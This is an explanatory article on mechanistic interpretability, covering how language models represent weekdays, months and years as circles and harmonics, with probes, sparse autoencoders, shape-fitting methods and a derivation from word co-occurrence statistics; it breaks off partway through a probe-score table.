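# Circles, Harmonics and Shells: How Neural Networks Represent Categorical Variables

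## What it means for a feature to be linear

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of trained neural networks, including how they represent categorical variables. A categorical variable, such as the day of the week, the month, or whether a text mentions a country, has a finite set of values. Networks often arrange these values in a recognisable shape. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that two language models place the seven day names in calendar order around a circle. In some other networks, the category depends on how far a point lies from a centre. These shapes drew attention because many of the field's tools assume that each property has one direction of its own. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Whether a circle contradicts it depends on what "linear"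 means, and researchers have used the word for several different claims.

### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. A list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. In language models, d usually ranges from several hundred to many thousands.

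A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a weekday". Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates and uses one without insisting on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that changing a feature's activation should change the behaviour tied to the concept it represents.

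The most common tool for finding a feature is the linear probe, a classifier trained on labeled activations. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector w, so the total is the dot product w · h, where h is the activation. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the threshold sets a flat boundary between "yes" and "no". Principal component analysis (PCA) works without labels. It finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plotting the points along the top two gives a two-dimensional view of data that may have thousands of dimensions.

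Networks appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions, which is possible if the features' directions overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it represented more of them in overlapping directions, since features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the approximation error and the use of many directions at once.

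All these methods show what information an activation contains. To learn whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activation partway through a computation and observe how the output changes. This is called steering, and it is commonly done by adding a multiple of a vector v, so that h becomes h + αv. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find that researchers often conflate the two questions, although a feature can be readable from a layer without affecting the output.

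### Versions of the hypothesis

The idea is older than the current language models. In word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues turned this into a general statement. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and an input in which the features take strengths x₁, x₂ and so on produces the activation

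h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Features may be complicated functions of the input, but the activations must be a linear function of the feature strengths. Lee and colleagues found that the number of new papers using the phrase rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

It was unclear how many features the statement covers until Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated a strong reading, on which all or nearly all the features a network uses have a single direction, from a weak reading, on which some or many do. Smith regards the weak version as well supported and the strong one as speculative, and argues that finding many linear features is little evidence about whether the rest are linear too. Lee and colleagues point out that no counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not among the "some". They propose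 making the claim about one named feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of inputs, so that a counterexample can refute it.

Neither reading settles how to treat a feature that occupies a plane. Engels and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that the model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute only the first. Their paper prompted a correction from Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated being one-dimensional with being linear in the mathematical sense, and argued that mathematical linearity is the more fundamental property.

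The mathematical version has two conditions. Olah calls one "Composition as Addition": when two features occur together, their vectors add. The other, "Intensity as Scaling", requires that a feature present more strongly has the same vector, only longer. Nothing in either condition limits a feature to one dimension. In the notation of Engels and colleagues the sum becomes

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers and not a single strength, and the matrix Vᵢ places that list in activation space. If every list has length one, this is the 2022 formula again. The scaling condition does restrict the shapes on offer. Every point of a multi-dimensional feature must sit on a ray from zero, so that moving outward along the ray means "more of the same" and a change of meaning requires a change of angle. A circle centred on zero meets the condition easily, with the angle giving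 the day and the radius giving how strongly the day is present.

Olah considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can read the feature back out, but left the question open. This is a separate requirement, because the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the network writes it. For example, if the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.5, 0.87), sixty degrees away, a probe along the cat direction gives a score of 0.5 to a happy text with no cat in it. The probe (1, −0.58) scores cat at 1 and happy at 0. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the same point in general terms. Stretching activation space along an axis also stretches a steering vector along that axis, while the matching probe has to shrink. They conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims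 about different mathematical objects, and they count the circles of days and months as compatible with linearity.

With two features in two dimensions, a clean probe always exists unless the two directions are the same or exactly opposite. Superposition makes clean probing harder because a probe for one feature picks up a little of every other active feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions are needed in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose a layer must store m features, of which at most k are active at once. If the decoder can be nonlinear, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If it must be linear, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and they proved that far fewer won't work. Ten times as many active features therefore require roughly ten times the dimensions with a nonlinear decoder, and closer to a hundred times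 with linear probes. A network could satisfy the additive formula exactly and still hold features that no linear probe can read accurately.

### A line, a plane and a ring

The ways in which a feature can depart from a single direction are easiest to see in two dimensions.

Take the sentiment of a film review, and suppose a network places hostile reviews at −1 along some direction, neutral ones at 0 and enthusiastic ones at +1. This feature lies on a line. One number describes it, and a probe along the line with a threshold of 0.5 picks out the enthusiastic reviews. (Even so, no single threshold isolates the neutral ones, because they sit between the other two groups. Having one dimension does not make every value of a feature linearly readable.)

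Days of the week can need a plane. Put seven points at equal spacing on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each following day 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further round. Monday then has coordinates (1, 0), Tuesday (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday (0.62, −0.78). A probe pointing at Monday has weights (1, 0), so the score of each day is the cosine of its angle from Monday:

| Day | Score of the Monday probe |
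|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.8 on the probe's output isolates Monday. Rotating the probe does the same for any other day, and seven such probes together recover the whole variable. Linear probes can therefore read a variable represented as a circle. Olah explains that this holds for multi-dimensional features in general because each specific property one might want to detect has a direction, even if the feature as a whole has none.

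A single direction cannot represent the circular arrangement of the days. The Monday probe gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, and only the second coordinate distinguishes them. Tilting the probe slightly would give all seven days different scores, but the probe would still project the loop onto a line, so days from opposite sides of the loop would end up next to each other.

A feature that occupies a plane is sometimes correctly described as a pair of one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude, which may split into two independent parts. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of its axes divides it into pieces that are statistically independent or never active together. The weekday feature meets this requirement because its coordinates constrain each other. For example, a point with first coordinate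 1 must have second coordinate 0.

Engels and colleagues explain their title in a footnote. They call their circular features "linear" because a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them, and "non-linear" only because that subspace has more than one dimension. The title therefore does not mean that linear methods cannot capture these features.

A linear probe can pick out only runs of neighbouring days on the circle, because a straight cut divides the circle into two arcs. For example, a probe pointing midway between Saturday and Sunday scores both at 0.90 and no other day above 0.22. No straight cut can separate Tuesday and Thursday, the days whose English names begin with T, from the other five, because Wednesday lies between them. A real network might store spelling elsewhere in activation space, where a probe could find it. More categories also leave less room for error. With twelve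 months on the circle, a probe pointing at January scores it at 1 and its nearest neighbours at 0.87, so the threshold must sit in a gap of 0.13, compared with 0.38 for weekdays.

Elhage and colleagues remarked that whether a representation is linear depends on what we take the features to be. The T-days are a toy example, and Lee and colleagues discuss a real one, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but probes on the same network reached 99 per cent when trained to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's.

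If the seven points are replaced with a tight cluster at the centre of the plane and a ring around it, no linear probe can separate the two. Suppose texts that mention a country fall in the cluster and all other texts fall on the ring. Any straight cut that keeps the cluster on one side leaves part of the ring there too. The information is fully present, since a classifier that computes x² + y² and checks whether the result is small makes no mistakes, but a weighted sum of x and y cannot do this. The arrangement also breaks Olah's scaling condition, because shrinking a point on the ring towards zero moves it into the cluster, which changes its category rather than its intensity. Networks with a feature that has no single direction do exist, at least when someone deliberately builds one. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a small text classifier as *Technical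 AI Safety Puzzle #1* in which, after a particular layer, seven of eight features each have a single direction and one does not.

So a failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent, and a successful one is weaker evidence of a linear representation than it looks. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew pairs of numbers at random from a square and passed them through 256 fixed random waves, then through a small untrained network. With about 100 hidden units in that network, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Trained and untrained networks did differ in the reverse test, which predicted the activations from the numbers. At a width of 1,024 units, a linear function of the two numbers accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the untrained network's activations, against 99 per cent in a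 network trained to output the numbers under a penalty on large weights.

Their reverse test is linear, so a feature that follows a curve faithfully can score badly on it, as they acknowledge. A circle of weekdays would fit poorly if the input were the day's angle, but exactly if the inputs were the sine and cosine of that angle. A good score for "Monday" alone could come from a circle, seven unrelated directions, or a tangle like the untrained network's. Telling these apart requires the positions of all seven days.

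## Finding circles for weekdays and months in language models

The seven weekdays are easy to plot in a plane once you know which plane to use, but a layer of Mistral 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and nothing marks the two that separate the weekdays. Engels and colleagues wanted to find such planes in Mistral 7B and the older GPT-2 without deciding beforehand to look for weekdays. They needed a way to generate candidate planes and a test of whether a plane holds one feature or several.

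### When a plane holds a single feature

They define a feature f as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs. The feature is active on those inputs and undefined on the rest. Over a large body of text, f produces a cloud of points, which may or may not break down into simpler clouds. To check, one rotates and shifts the axes and divides the new coordinates into two groups, a and b:

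Rf + c = (a, b)

Here R is a rotation and c a constant shift. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c satisfies either of two conditions. One is separability:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

This means that knowing a gives no information about b. A multidimensional normal distribution is always separable, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. The other condition is that the cloud is a mixture:

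p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b)

The factor δ(b) puts all its probability at b = 0, and w is a fraction between 0 and 1. So on a share w of the inputs, b is zero and only a varies, and these inputs occupy a separate region. The paper's example is dog breed, stored with one coordinate per breed. Every breed is then equally far from every other, an arrangement called a simplex. When the beagle coordinate is on, the others are off, so the apparent multi-dimensional feature is a set of yes-or-no features that never occur together.

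Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so the search uses two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information between the two groups, the number of bits that one reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A score near zero means the feature separates. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

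where the maximum runs over all directions v and shifts c. It gives the largest share of points that a single thin, flat band can contain, with ε (0.1 in their tests) setting how thin the band is relative to the spread of the points. A high score suggests a mixture. A good candidate for an irreducible feature therefore has a high S and a low M.

If the seven weekdays form tight, equally common clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon, no thin band holds more than two of them, so M is 2/7, or about 0.29. Points spread evenly round the whole circle would have an M of about 0.22. With ten equally common dog breeds, the band where the beagle coordinate is zero contains nine of the ten, so M is 0.9. The heptagon also has an S of nearly two bits, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the day considerably. Neither score depends on which day is at which corner, so shuffling the seven names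 would leave both unchanged. The scores can identify a plane that does not break down into simpler parts, but calendar order has to be observed separately.

The definition is also purely statistical. Engels and colleagues considered an intervention-based alternative, in which a representation is reducible if its parts can perform the same function separately. They rejected it for their search because it requires choosing a set of prompts, which would have prevented the search from being open-ended.

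### From dictionary directions to a picture

The candidate planes came from sparse autoencoders. Two directions are enough to span a circle's plane, but an autoencoder with only two would have to activate both for nearly every point, which the training penalty discourages. With more directions, it can space them round the circle so that each covers a short arc. In Engels and colleagues' tests on artificial data, an autoencoder with two directions used both for every point, while one with ten spread them round the circle and activated only some at a time. Neighbouring directions in such a ring point almost the same way, so a circular feature should appear in the autoencoder's dictionary as a group of similar directions.

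The first step is to train an autoencoder or use an existing one. For GPT-2, they used a published autoencoder for layer 7 with roughly 25,000 directions. For Mistral, they trained their own on more than a billion tokens, with 65,536 directions per layer.

The second step is to cluster the directions by the angles between them. The researchers used a standard algorithm to divide the GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters. The Mistral dictionary was too large for that algorithm, so they linked each direction to the two most similar to it, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and counted each connected group as a cluster. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.) This method suits circles because a series of close neighbours connects even the dissimilar directions on opposite sides. Too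 low a cutoff merges the whole dictionary into one cluster, and too high a cutoff puts every direction in its own cluster. The weekday cluster appeared across a fairly stable range of cutoffs in between.

Third, they passed activations from ordinary text through the autoencoder and rebuilt each one using only the directions in a single cluster, skipping any activation in which none of those directions was active. This removes most of the other information in the activation, such as the topic of the sentence. Finally, they plotted the rebuilt points along their principal components and inspected the plots, or computed S and M for the points. On artificial data with two circles in separate planes, the procedure recovered both almost exactly.

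They looked at plots for roughly 500 of the 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, and three stood out. These showed the weekdays, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a loop. The loops were usually clearest on the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was present and corresponded to the loop's radius, so the full arrangement is closer to a cone than to a flat ring, which fits Olah's scaling condition.

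The scores helped narrow the search, but someone still had to recognise the calendar clusters. Ranked by S multiplied by (1 − M), with each score averaged over several planes, the weekdays came 9th of 1,000 clusters, the years 15th and the months 28th. When the two scores were combined another way, the weekdays and years rose to 8th and 12th, but the months fell to 105th. Clusters for the tokens "such" and "B" also ranked near the top.

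The order of the names is the strongest part of this evidence, because the procedure did not use it. Seven names can go around a circle in 360 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and twelve months in almost 20 million. Looking at several planes per cluster makes a chance match somewhat more likely, but not nearly enough to explain the order of the months.

They inspected roughly 2,000 of about 2,700 clusters in Mistral and found the weekdays and months again, but no other feature that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The two loops also contained "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January. This suggests that the arrangement follows meaning rather than just a list of seven or twelve memorised names.

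The search had three hits in about 500 clusters and two in about 2,000, so circles do not seem to be a common format. Engels and colleagues say they do not know why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, the clustering may be too weak, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, or there may simply not be many. The search could not establish which explanation was right. It relied on people looking at two-dimensional plots for shapes they could name, and the circle was already familiar from earlier work on small networks trained to do modular addition. Researchers also disagree about how well sparse autoencoders capture curved arrangements. A plot cannot show whether a model uses the plane in its computation, so Engels and colleagues followed the search with interventions.

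### Whether distances in the loop mean anything

Points can be in the right order but have the wrong spacing. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) set out conditions under which distances in activation space would match distances between the values. They treat a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, going the shorter way round the year.

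Their first assumption is that a feature's values correspond one to one and continuously with directions in activation space, so the representation has the same topology as the feature. A range of years gives an unbroken curve, and a yearly cycle gives a closed loop. Any seven distinct points would satisfy the assumption for seven separate weekdays, so it constrains their arrangement only if the seven names refer to points in a continuous week.

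The second assumption concerns nearby values. It holds that the cosine similarity between their directions is a smooth function g of the squared distance between them, and that it falls as the distance grows. If all activations have length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). For values a small distance D apart, the cosine similarity is about 1 + g′(0)D², so the distance between their activations is about

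√(−2g′(0)) × D

The factor in front is the same everywhere on the curve, so adding up many small steps proves a theorem that the length of any path along the curve equals the length of the matching path through the feature's values, times one constant. The theorem does not apply to shortcuts through the space inside the loop. Two dates six months apart may be closer in a straight line than they are along the curve.

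Modell and colleagues tested this on colour names, the dates of the year, and the years of the twentieth century. The representations of colours and dates came from an OpenAI text-embedding model, and those of years came from GPT-2 by the autoencoder method of Engels and colleagues. They measured distance along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and following the links. For dates, this distance had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar, while the support from colours was weaker.

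The years were in nearly perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart, so the spacing did not match the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year, and the correlation for spacing rose to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model might plausibly separate recent years more finely because people write about them more. But Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the first scale had failed on the same hundred years, so the 0.99 shows a good fit to those data without testing a prediction.

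For weekdays and months they give plots but no distance test. In the first two principal components, the Mistral loops look like the circles that Engels and colleagues published, but the third shows them bending up and down as they go round. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also describes the months undulating in a third component. Modell and colleagues suggest that the curve bends this way because each extra dimension it bends into increases the number of properties a linear readout can recover.

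The approach requires a good initial guess at the distance between values, which is easy to make for dates and hard for emotions. Measuring along the curve is also fragile, because one false link across the loop creates a shortcut that makes many distances wrong. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. For the text embeddings, the match appeared only after PCA had reduced the data to a few dimensions, and the discarded components often had clear structure too.

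### Scoring rival shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the guess into a contest. They wrote down seven candidate shapes, each as a formula for how far apart two labels should be. On a line, the distance is the difference between the labels. For clusters, it is 0 within a category and 1 between any two categories, which makes a simplex. For a circle, with labels scaled so that 0 and 1 are the start and end of the cycle, it is

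d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the difference between the labels. This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1.

For each candidate, the method first builds the ideal arrangement of the labels in three dimensions. It then fits a linear map W from the activations to that arrangement and checks the map on activations left out of the fit. The score is based on the stress,

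stress = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where the sums run over pairs of held-out activations x. Lower stress is better. Tiblias and colleagues report its negative logarithm, so higher scores are better.

Their prompts describe three people who each did something at a stated time, followed by the start of an answer, such as "The first person that took a bus was". One version asks about dates, and another asks which person acted in a given season. These are the scores for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over 500 random resamplings of the data:

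| Candidate shape | Dates | Seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.27 | 6.52 |
| Circle, distance counted along the edge | 2.21 | 2.92 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 |
| Semicircle, logarithmic scale | 1.96 | 6.43 |
| Line | 1.85 | 6.31 |
| Line, logarithmic scale | 1.23 | 6.23 |
| Separate clusters | 0.46 | 6.85 |

A circle fits best for dates, while clusters fit best for seasons. This was mostly true across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Since both versions describe the same kind of events, the model seems to rearrange the dates to suit the question. This is more interesting than finding another circle, because it means that even a single model may not represent the calendar with one fixed shape.

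The margins are small, however. A semicircle, which puts 31 December as far as possible from 1 January, scores 2.15 against the circle's 2.27. In ordinary cross-validation, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the second, third or fourth. Only the 500 resamplings separated them, and a stable ranking on one dataset doesn't show that the top shape is correct. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid arrangements at once. When the question had only two answers, warm month or cold month, six of the seven shapes tied exactly.

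### How a fit can return the shape it started from

That tie is the extreme case of a general problem with supervised searches. Suppose a model stored the seven weekdays in seven unrelated directions, with no circle. In a space of six or more dimensions, a linear map (with a shift) can send seven such points exactly to any seven targets, whether those lie on a circle in calendar order, on a circle in alphabetical order, or on a straight line. A supervised method would cleanly produce whichever arrangement the researcher had specified. Testing the map on held-out sentences would not reveal the problem if those sentences contained the same seven names.

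Tiblias and colleagues checked that their method does not fit arbitrary labels equally well. When they randomised the labels for one task, scores fell from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5. For a variable with few values, a stricter control is to rename the categories consistently, so that every Monday becomes a Thursday, for example, and see whether calendar order still scores higher than the other orders. Another is to leave one day out of the fit. If the circle is real, the missing day should land between its neighbours, whereas it would land near the middle if the days had unrelated directions. Their date task comes closer to this standard than a weekday task would, because it spreads at most 500 activations over 365 dates, so some held-out dates were not used to fit the map.

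Reducing the number of dimensions before fitting the circle also helps. Engels and colleagues kept only the top five principal components when they fitted a circle for their interventions. In five dimensions, a linear map can't send seven points to arbitrary positions.

The labels can also introduce an assumption. Tiblias and colleagues found that durations from one day to four years fell on a logarithmic scale, but they note that this may be an artefact of their list of durations, which was itself spaced roughly logarithmically.

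A shape can fit examples of a concept well but barely distinguish them from examples without it. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) enclosed each concept in a region of preset shape, a cone cut off at an inner and an outer radius. When fitted to 50 examples of a concept, the region contained about 94 per cent of new examples on average. But for visual concepts, it contained examples without the concept almost as often. With equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, only 50 to 55 per cent of those inside the region had it, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

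Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the subspaces they found. Adding noise to as few as two of those dimensions, at the words giving the date, lowered the model's accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the information in those subspaces, but not that the information forms a circle rather than a semicircle, since noise in the same plane would damage either.

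### Learning the curve instead of choosing it

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes the list of candidate shapes. The method, called the Manifold Probe, starts from the assumption that an activation x is the sum of a part that depends on the value of interest, z, and a part that depends on everything else:

x = φ(z) + η

The Manifold Probe aims to recover φ, the curve that the activations trace as z varies. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year, but the Manifold Probe learns the target along with the weights. It finds the function f(z) that a weighted sum of the activations can predict most accurately, then a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For a flat circle of dates, the first two would be a sine and a cosine of the position in the year, without having to be specified in advance. This stage shows what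 a linear readout can recover. A second stage regresses the activations on those functions to find the directions in which the model writes them. The curve is the sum of the functions, each multiplied by its writing direction.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States, with half of each set held out. For release dates, the most predictable function was very close to the year, which an earlier linear probe had found. Modell's probe also found functions that the earlier work had missed. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, five of them roughly corresponded to individual decades, though a linear readout explained only 34 to 44 per cent of the variation in each. For places, many functions corresponded to particular states.

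Adding points from the learned curve to the activations shifted the model's answers about release dates towards the chosen year. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had disappeared by layer 20. The curve can therefore influence the model's answers as well as be extracted by a probe, at least in the earlier layers.

Modell's method still needs labels, and for large models it may need tens of thousands of examples. It also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of z, which is rarely quite true. If texts about Sunday mention church and football more than texts about Tuesday do, the average Sunday activation partly represents church and football, and the probe will include them in the weekday curve. Finally, the method assumes that the curve is smooth. The fit penalises functions that bend sharply between neighbouring values, so the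 researcher has to supply the order and spacing of the values, and the method favours curves that match them.

Assuming a continuous curve is reasonable for release dates, but whether weekdays lie on one is disputed. A smooth curve through seven weekday clusters passes through regions where the model may never place a representation. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift towards the next day in Mistral, while *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) describes weekday clusters that different contexts move without rotating them along the ring. A method that assumes a continuous curve cannot settle this disagreement, because it will fit one in either case.

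## How word co-occurrence produces a circle and its harmonics

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a network trained on text would arrange the months in a circle. They derive the circle from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They prove the result for word embeddings and compare the predicted shapes with the activations of a language model. Their calculation also shows that the visible circle is the largest of several circles in separate planes, and the smaller ones affect what a linear probe can read.

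### From word counts to vectors

Word-embedding programs such as word2vec learn only from pairs of words that occur close together. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a word picked at random from the text is word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from that with

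Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The value is 0 for a pair that co-occurs exactly as often as expected by chance, about 0.67 for a pair that co-occurs twice as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs. When co-occurrence differs only modestly from chance, the value is very close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, a standard measure of word association.

In a 2025 paper, Karkada and three co-authors had shown that training word2vec is approximately the same as choosing one vector w per word so that the dot products wᵢ · wⱼ match Mᵢⱼ as closely as possible. With 25,000 words and far fewer dimensions, an exact match is usually impossible. The best approximation uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v, one per word, that M simply multiplies by a constant:

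Mv = λv

The constant λ is its eigenvalue. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the eigenvectors scaled to length 1, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, then coordinate number μ of word i is

√λμ × φμ(i)

Each eigenvector therefore gives one axis, and its eigenvalue determines how far the words spread along it. When the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M fully, the shape of a small group of words, such as the months, depends only on the part of M that concerns those words.

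### Why the eigenvectors are waves

Suppose that the value of M for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. It is plausible for a calendar, since no month has a privileged position in the cycle. Write C(d) for the value at distance d, counting the shorter way round. For the days of the week, with values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at distances 0 to 3, the first three rows of M are:

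| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Wed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Each row is the one above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix with this pattern is circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines. To see why, number the days from 0 to 6 and give day j the value cos(2πnj/7), a wave that completes n cycles in a week. Multiplying by M replaces each day's value with a weighted sum of all seven. The two days at distance d on either side of day j contribute

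C(d) [cos(2πn(j + d)/7) + cos(2πn(j − d)/7)] = 2C(d) cos(2πnd/7) × cos(2πnj/7)

The last factor is the value that day j had to begin with, and nothing else on the right depends on j. So M multiplies every day's value by the same number,

λₙ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos(2πn/7) + 2C(2) cos(4πn/7) + 2C(3) cos(6πn/7)

which makes the wave an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₙ. The same argument works for the sine wave of that frequency and gives the same eigenvalue. The days therefore spread equally along a cosine axis and a sine axis, which puts them on a circle. Such a pair is a harmonic. Seven days have room for three, with one, two and three cycles per week, and day j has the coordinates

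√(2/7) × [√λ₁ cos(2πj/7), √λ₁ sin(2πj/7), √λ₂ cos(4πj/7), √λ₂ sin(4πj/7), √λ₃ cos(6πj/7), √λ₃ sin(6πj/7)]

A seventh eigenvector, with n = 0, has the same value for every day, so it marks a word as a day of the week without distinguishing between the days. Subtracting the average position of the seven days removes it.

The symmetry guarantees waves, but it doesn't guarantee that the calendar-order circle will be the most visible one. That requires λ₁ to be the largest eigenvalue, which happens when C falls steadily with distance. If writers instead mentioned each day mostly alongside the days two days before or after it, such as Monday with Saturday and Wednesday, λ₃ would be the largest. A plot of the top two components would then show the days around the circle in the order Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday.

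In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that C falls off roughly exponentially for both months and years. For a cycle, they place the values between −1 and 1, so that a full turn has length 2, and use

C(x) = Σ exp(−|x + 2m|/σ)

where the sum runs over all whole numbers m and σ sets how slowly the association fades. The sum is there because an April that appears near a January may belong to the same year, the year before or the year after. With many values in the cycle, the size of harmonic n is proportional to

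aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

and its eigenvalue to the square of that. For a cycle of L values, the exact eigenvalues are proportional to

(1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πn/L) + q²), with q = e^(−2/(σL))

Here q is the factor by which the association drops from one value to the next, ignoring the small contributions from wrapping around the circle. If σ is small, words barely associate even with their neighbours, the 1 in the denominator of aₙ dominates, and the low harmonics are nearly equal. If σ is large, aₙ falls as 1/n, so the first circle is clearly larger than the others.

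### Seven days in six dimensions

The weekday values in the table above mean that neighbouring days co-occur 67 per cent more often than chance, days two apart 29 per cent more often, and days three apart 13 per cent more often. These are invented numbers, but the whole geometry follows from them. The formula for λₙ gives:

| Harmonic | Eigenvalue | Share of variance between days | Radius | Order of the days round the circle |
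|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 60.6% | 0.61 | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.48 | 22.7% | 0.37 | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 0.36 | 16.7% | 0.32 | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

A plot of the top two principal components shows only the first row, a perfect heptagon in calendar order, and leaves out about 39 per cent of the variance. A slower exponential decay would strengthen the first circle but never produce a flat one. For any σ, the first harmonic holds at most about 66 per cent of the variance for seven values, or about 61 per cent for a long cycle such as the 365 dates of the year.

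The hidden part makes the distances between days more even. In the plot, Monday is 0.53 from Tuesday and 1.18 from Thursday, more than twice as far. In all six dimensions, the squared distance between two days d steps apart is 2(C(0) − C(d)), so Monday is 1.00 from Tuesday, 1.22 from Wednesday and 1.32 from Thursday. Neighbouring days are still the closest, but Tuesday is only about a quarter closer to Monday than Thursday is.

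The second harmonic also explains why the months bend up and down in the third principal component. A wave with two cycles per year rises and falls twice while the months go round once, which gives the loop a saddle shape. In the derivation from word counts, the bends appear because C isn't a pure cosine. Modell and colleagues suggested that the bends serve linear readouts, but the derivation doesn't assume any such purpose, and the extra readability is a by-product.

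That extra readability is substantial. On the first circle alone, a linear probe can pick out only the 42 runs of consecutive days, out of 126 ways to divide the week into two non-empty groups with one group labelled "yes". The set {Monday, Wednesday, Friday} is not one of them. On the third harmonic's circle, however, Friday, Wednesday and Monday sit next to one another. A probe in that plane pointing at Wednesday gives these scores, before allowing for the circle's radius:

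| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1.00 |
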